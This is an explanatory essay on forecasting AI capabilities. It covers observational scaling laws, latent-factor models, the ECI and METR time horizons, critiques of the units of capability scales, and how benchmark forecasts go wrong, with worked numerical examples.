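Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, including 18 confirmed AI discoveries. The evidence pointed to a weaker acceleration in mathematics, where AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists before the large results of the autumn. Seven long-running records of better algorithms, such as faster chess programs and quicker ways to train a small network, showed no clear acceleration.

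The result for algorithms is hard to explain by either a general improvement in reasoning or targeted training. Better general reasoning should have helped with algorithms. Targeted training should have helped too, because a computer can score a program's speed at least as easily as it can check a proof. The comparison lists several possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on computing to look for security flaws, some tasks may be inherently harder for language models, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. If secrecy is the main reason, the public record is weak evidence of how general the improvement was.

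Understanding AI suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. METR's recent finding that models design poor AI evaluations is consistent with this. Developers can train models on proofs far more easily than on evaluation designs, because no program can check whether a design is good.

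## Forecasting a specific skill from general factors

If a few general factors drive progress in many skills, they should also predict how well a future model will do at any one of them. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the factors for existing models from their scores on many benchmarks.
2. Relate the factors to something people can know about a future model, such as its release date or the amount of computation in its training.
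3. Fit a logistic curve that converts the factors into a score on the target skill.
4. Check the predictions against models or tasks set aside before the fitting began.

Testing the formula on models left out of the fit matters because a flexible enough formula can fit any set of past scores. The strictest test leaves out the strongest models, since a real forecast concerns models stronger than any in the data.

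In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 on an index like the ECI and a slope of 0.2 per index point. The expected score is

*score = σ(0.2 × (index − 160))*

A model at 150 scores 12%, one at 160 scores 50% and one at 170 scores 88%. If the best models gain 15 points a year, they go from 12% to 88% in 20/15 years, or 16 months. If the true difficulty is 165 rather than 160, the best models reach each of these scores four months later than forecast, and on the day the forecaster expects 50%, the best model scores 27%.

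That pace is realistic. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or 13 to 16 points a year on the published index. The range depends on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used to set the index's scale.

### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or training computation. Researchers usually establish one by training a series of models, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the benchmark scores of 77 published models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variance in the scores, and the first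 alone for nearly 80%.

Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues therefore used two equations:

*components = family's rate × log(computation) + family's constant*

*score on the target = σ(weights × components + constant)*

In their standard test, they fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, then used it to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more. The targets included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, among them three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Predictions based on the components had much smaller errors than predictions based on computation. They often located the point where scores would start rising sharply, even when the weaker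 models did little better than chance. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers made the test harder by fitting the equation only to even weaker models and computing the components without GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

The researchers also used weaker models' results to predict how GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks for agents. The predictions were accurate, but only the top tenth of the models had been set aside for testing, so the test covered very few predictions. Programming scores mattered most for predicting agent performance, and a plain average of all benchmarks would have given them less weight.

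The method needs the target model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so somebody must already have built and tested the model. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict models that nobody has trained yet. In their formula, each skill depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and a constant for the family:

*skill = family's constant + a × log(size) + b × log(text) + c × log(size) × log(text)*

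All families share *a*, *b* and *c*, so testing one small model is enough to estimate the constant. Suppose small models of a certain size typically score 40% on a benchmark and large ones score 60%. If a new family's small model scores 50%, its log odds are 0.41 above the typical value. Adding the same amount to the large model's log odds raises its predicted score from 60% to 69%.

Maia Polo and colleagues hid the scores of all but the smallest model in a family, predicted them, and repeated this for other families on twelve benchmarks. The prediction errors were similar to or smaller than those of a version that fitted a separate curve to each benchmark, so assuming that a few skills underlie all twelve reduced accuracy little, if at all.

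None of those twelve benchmarks tests programming. The researchers nevertheless predicted with decent accuracy how well Llama 3 70B would complete code, using its estimated skills and other models' coding scores. The skill they call reasoning, which they had inferred largely from mathematics, science and logic questions, mattered most by far. This is roughly what we would expect if gains in ability come from a few general factors, though the test covered only two versions of one model.

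Both methods predict a single score. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, added a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. They used 285 models and set aside about ten larger ones, such as Qwen-2-72B. Nearly all the ranges contained the actual score. The ranges were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Scores on these two did not rise cleanly with model size, so more data of the same kind would have narrowed the ranges only a little.

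### Rating the questions

These methods all infer what a benchmark requires from models' scores on it, whereas the ADeLe Team rates the requirements directly. Its rubrics describe levels of demand on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. One scale, called volume, represents how long a person would need for the task. The team rates every question on every scale and records how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. It then compares this profile with a new question's ratings to predict the model's chance of answering correctly, even if no model has tried the question.

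The team tested the predictions on 15 models. It measured how often the predictions gave a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it answered wrongly. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The values ran from 0.78 to 0.88 for kinds of task already in the data, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for kinds the team had left out. The average fell only from about 0.82 to 0.80, so the profiles predicted results on unfamiliar tasks nearly as well.

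This measure covers only the order of the questions, so a method could rank every question correctly and still predict 40% for a model that scores 70%. The 15 models, which include OpenAI's o1, date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have long since surpassed them. Forecasting a future model's performance would also require that model's profile, which means extrapolating 18 abilities instead of one.

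### Whether one factor or several predicts better

| Method | What it needs to know about the target model | Number of factors | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on standard benchmarks | Three | Stronger models |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Size, training text and a smaller relative's scores | Three | Larger models in the same family |
| Cai and colleagues | Size, training text and a smaller relative's scores | Four | Larger models in the same family |
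| ADeLe Team | Results on rated questions | 18, defined in advance | Questions from other kinds of task |

Several factors generally predicted better than one. Ruan and colleagues got their best results with three factors in most experiments, and Maia Polo and colleagues also did best with three when they combined two leaderboards. Cai and colleagues chose four using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The score on that criterion improved sharply from one factor to three and levelled off after four.

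Each study built on the previous one's collection of models, so the three are not independent confirmations. The improvement may also be small, since Zhu's three factors predicted hidden scores only slightly better than a plain average did.

Extra factors help most when the target skill depends on something that developers can change separately from other abilities. Instruction tuning, for example, greatly improves instruction following but has mixed or small effects on reasoning. A forecaster using only one factor would have to predict that tuning improves either every skill or none.

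Skills also respond differently to the same resources. In Cai and colleagues' estimates, multiplying the amount of training text raised mathematical skill nearly twice as much as multiplying model size by the same factor (coefficients of 0.77 and 0.43). For common-sense reasoning, model size mattered more (0.84, versus 0.38 for text). Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore differ in mathematical skill because one was smaller and trained on more text.

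But each additional number a method uses has to be estimated from limited data, so a simpler method can predict better. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all models the same slope in METR's time-horizon formula, instead of estimating one for each, predicted held-out results better on all but one of twelve measures.

### What the ECI predicts

The ECI's curves fit fairly well on benchmarks with many scores, but those scores were among the data used to fit the curves. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how well the index would forecast scores on a new benchmark.

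Time horizons make a better target because METR measures them separately. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and kept the rest for validation:

*time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)*

Ho and colleagues report that capability, measured on their original scale, accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. A reader's notes on their paper give the figure for the held-out models as 75%.

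Even 85% leaves sizeable errors. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37 minutes, while METR measured 59. Part of the agreement arises because both measures rose over time.

The general index still did better than most single benchmarks. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median share of variance explained was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing their average would, although its tasks and METR's are both mostly about software. FrontierMath explained 97% of the variance, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

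When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

The index's errors on single benchmarks follow a pattern by developer. Claude models, for example, score better on software repair than the index predicts. A forecaster could correct for this by adding a constant for each developer, much as Maia Polo and colleagues do for each model family. The correction would work only while the developer's priorities stayed the same.

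### Whether the scale has meaningful units

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a forecast in index points can't tell us how much more capable models will become, because no existing scale can measure this. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. On the ECI, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88% only because Epoch AI chose the logistic curve. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted Ho and colleagues' data about equally well.

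Time horizons have real units, but they are units of human time. Lewis points out that the horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a larger gain than all earlier progress in AI. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, exponential growth in time horizons could reflect steady growth in ability. The same doubt would apply to *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' results to place new tasks on a scale of human completion time.

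Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but concedes that other things we care about may not change in proportion. Lewis thinks even the first claim is too strong.

Lewis's second argument matters more for forecasting. Benchmark designers choose tasks that can separate current models from those expected soon, so the benchmarks change along with the models. The ECI and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many tested the kind of reasoning that new models had just learned. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Lewis suspects that these features of the benchmarks may have produced the apparent speed-up in both measures, in which case they don't independently confirm it. He calls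 the evidence far from conclusive, because the ECI's method is designed to allow for differences in sharpness and may have done so correctly.

The objection about units doesn't apply to predictions about existing models. An analyst could stretch the index unevenly, adjust every benchmark's curve to match, and predict the same scores. Extrapolating to future models does depend on the units, because the forecaster has to decide on which scale progress will be linear.

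Suppose the best model's index rose from 140 to 150 in the past eight months. If it rises another 10 points in the next eight, it will reach 160, which predicts a score of 50% on the benchmark in the first example. The same progress can be measured as a time horizon that doubles every five index points, and so rose from one hour to four. If the horizon grows by another three hours in the next eight months, it will reach seven, which corresponds to an index of 154 and a predicted score of 23%. Past data can show which scale has produced the straighter trend, but that scale may not continue to do so.

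If the trend holds, forecasters can still predict that a model released by a certain date will score about 50% on a named benchmark. Anyone can check that prediction without deciding what a point of capability means. But forecasters can't conclude from the trend that the model will be twice as capable. Lewis accepts that the scales rank models in roughly the right order, and he recommends arguing about specific outcomes, such as security incidents or unemployment.

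### How forecasts go wrong

Forecasts are least reliable for tasks that models have barely begun to solve, which are the tasks people most want to forecast. Suppose a model with an index of 130 answers 2 of 100 questions correctly, and a newer model with an index of 135 answers a few more. The table shows when a logistic curve through these two points would reach 50% if the index rises by 15 points a year.

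| Newer model's score | Estimated difficulty | Time until 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 177 | 33 months |
| 4% | 157 | 18 months |
| 5% | 151 | 12 months |

One more correct answer in a hundred can make the forecast date more than a year earlier. Ho and colleagues had this problem with their newest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well. They thought they had probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks were.

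New training methods can break the trend. Ho and colleagues checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. All the models that advanced the frontier in the following period were reasoning models, and the authors had picked the date as close to a worst case. Extending the trend would have slightly underestimated model ability over the following year, and an error that small is mildly reassuring.

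A forecaster may also struggle to detect such a break reliably. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

The gain from a new method is easier to predict once someone has tried the method on weak models. Ruan and colleagues did this with chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. They fitted one curve to weak models that wrote out their reasoning and another to weak models that answered directly, and the curves predicted how much stronger models would gain. This approach can't predict the gain from a method that hasn't been invented, because there are no results to fit a curve to.

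The third problem comes from choosing questions because models fail them. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, and a current model has a 30% chance of guessing the answer to each. The designer runs the model once and keeps the 700 or so questions it got wrong. The model's score on this new benchmark starts at 0%, but if the designer runs it again, it scores about 30%. If a new model that was no better also scored 30%, a forecaster comparing the new score with the original 0% would mistake the difference for progress.

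Real questions differ in difficulty, so the rebound is usually smaller. But selection also fills a benchmark with questions that test the particular weaknesses of current models. If developers then work on those weaknesses, scores can rise much faster than a general index predicts.

### Mathematical forecasts that can now be scored

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. Four months later, they had scores for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model in their original data. The predictions held up, including those for subtraction and multiplication. This is a genuine forecast of mathematical performance, though only for very elementary mathematics and over a short period.

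Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the chance that a model would solve a competition-style problem at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k. They estimated each problem's difficulty from seven models, then accurately predicted how pass@k changes with k for three larger ones. The larger models already existed, so this tested extrapolation to greater size but not to later methods.

Research-level mathematics progressed less smoothly. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks in their data, which included FrontierMath Tier 4, were still well beyond the leading models' abilities. Yet the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

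The index's equation shows how hard this was to foresee. At 15 points a year, the index rises 17.5 points in fourteen months. The table gives the score a forecaster would have predicted for each slope, starting from 5%.

| Assumed slope per index point | Predicted score in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 98% |

This is a reconstruction after the event, and Epoch AI corrected the problems in the meantime. But it shows that the same general trend was compatible with either modest progress or near-perfect scores. Nobody could have estimated the slope well while almost every model scored near zero.

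We therefore can't tell from the outcome whether mathematics followed general ability. Tier 4 may have a steep slope, so that ordinary progress on the index was enough to produce the outcome. Or mathematical ability may have risen faster than the index because developers worked on it. To separate these explanations, researchers could calculate a general index without any mathematics benchmarks and see how well it predicts mathematics scores in later models. Epoch AI's mathematics index doesn't provide this test, because its benchmarks also count towards the general index.

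Open problems are even harder to forecast, because each can be solved for the first time only once. Researchers could give successive models the same list of problems and the same budget, starting from a result like that of DeepMind's agent, which solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. But published solutions can enter the training data of later models, and removing solved problems would leave a harder list each time.
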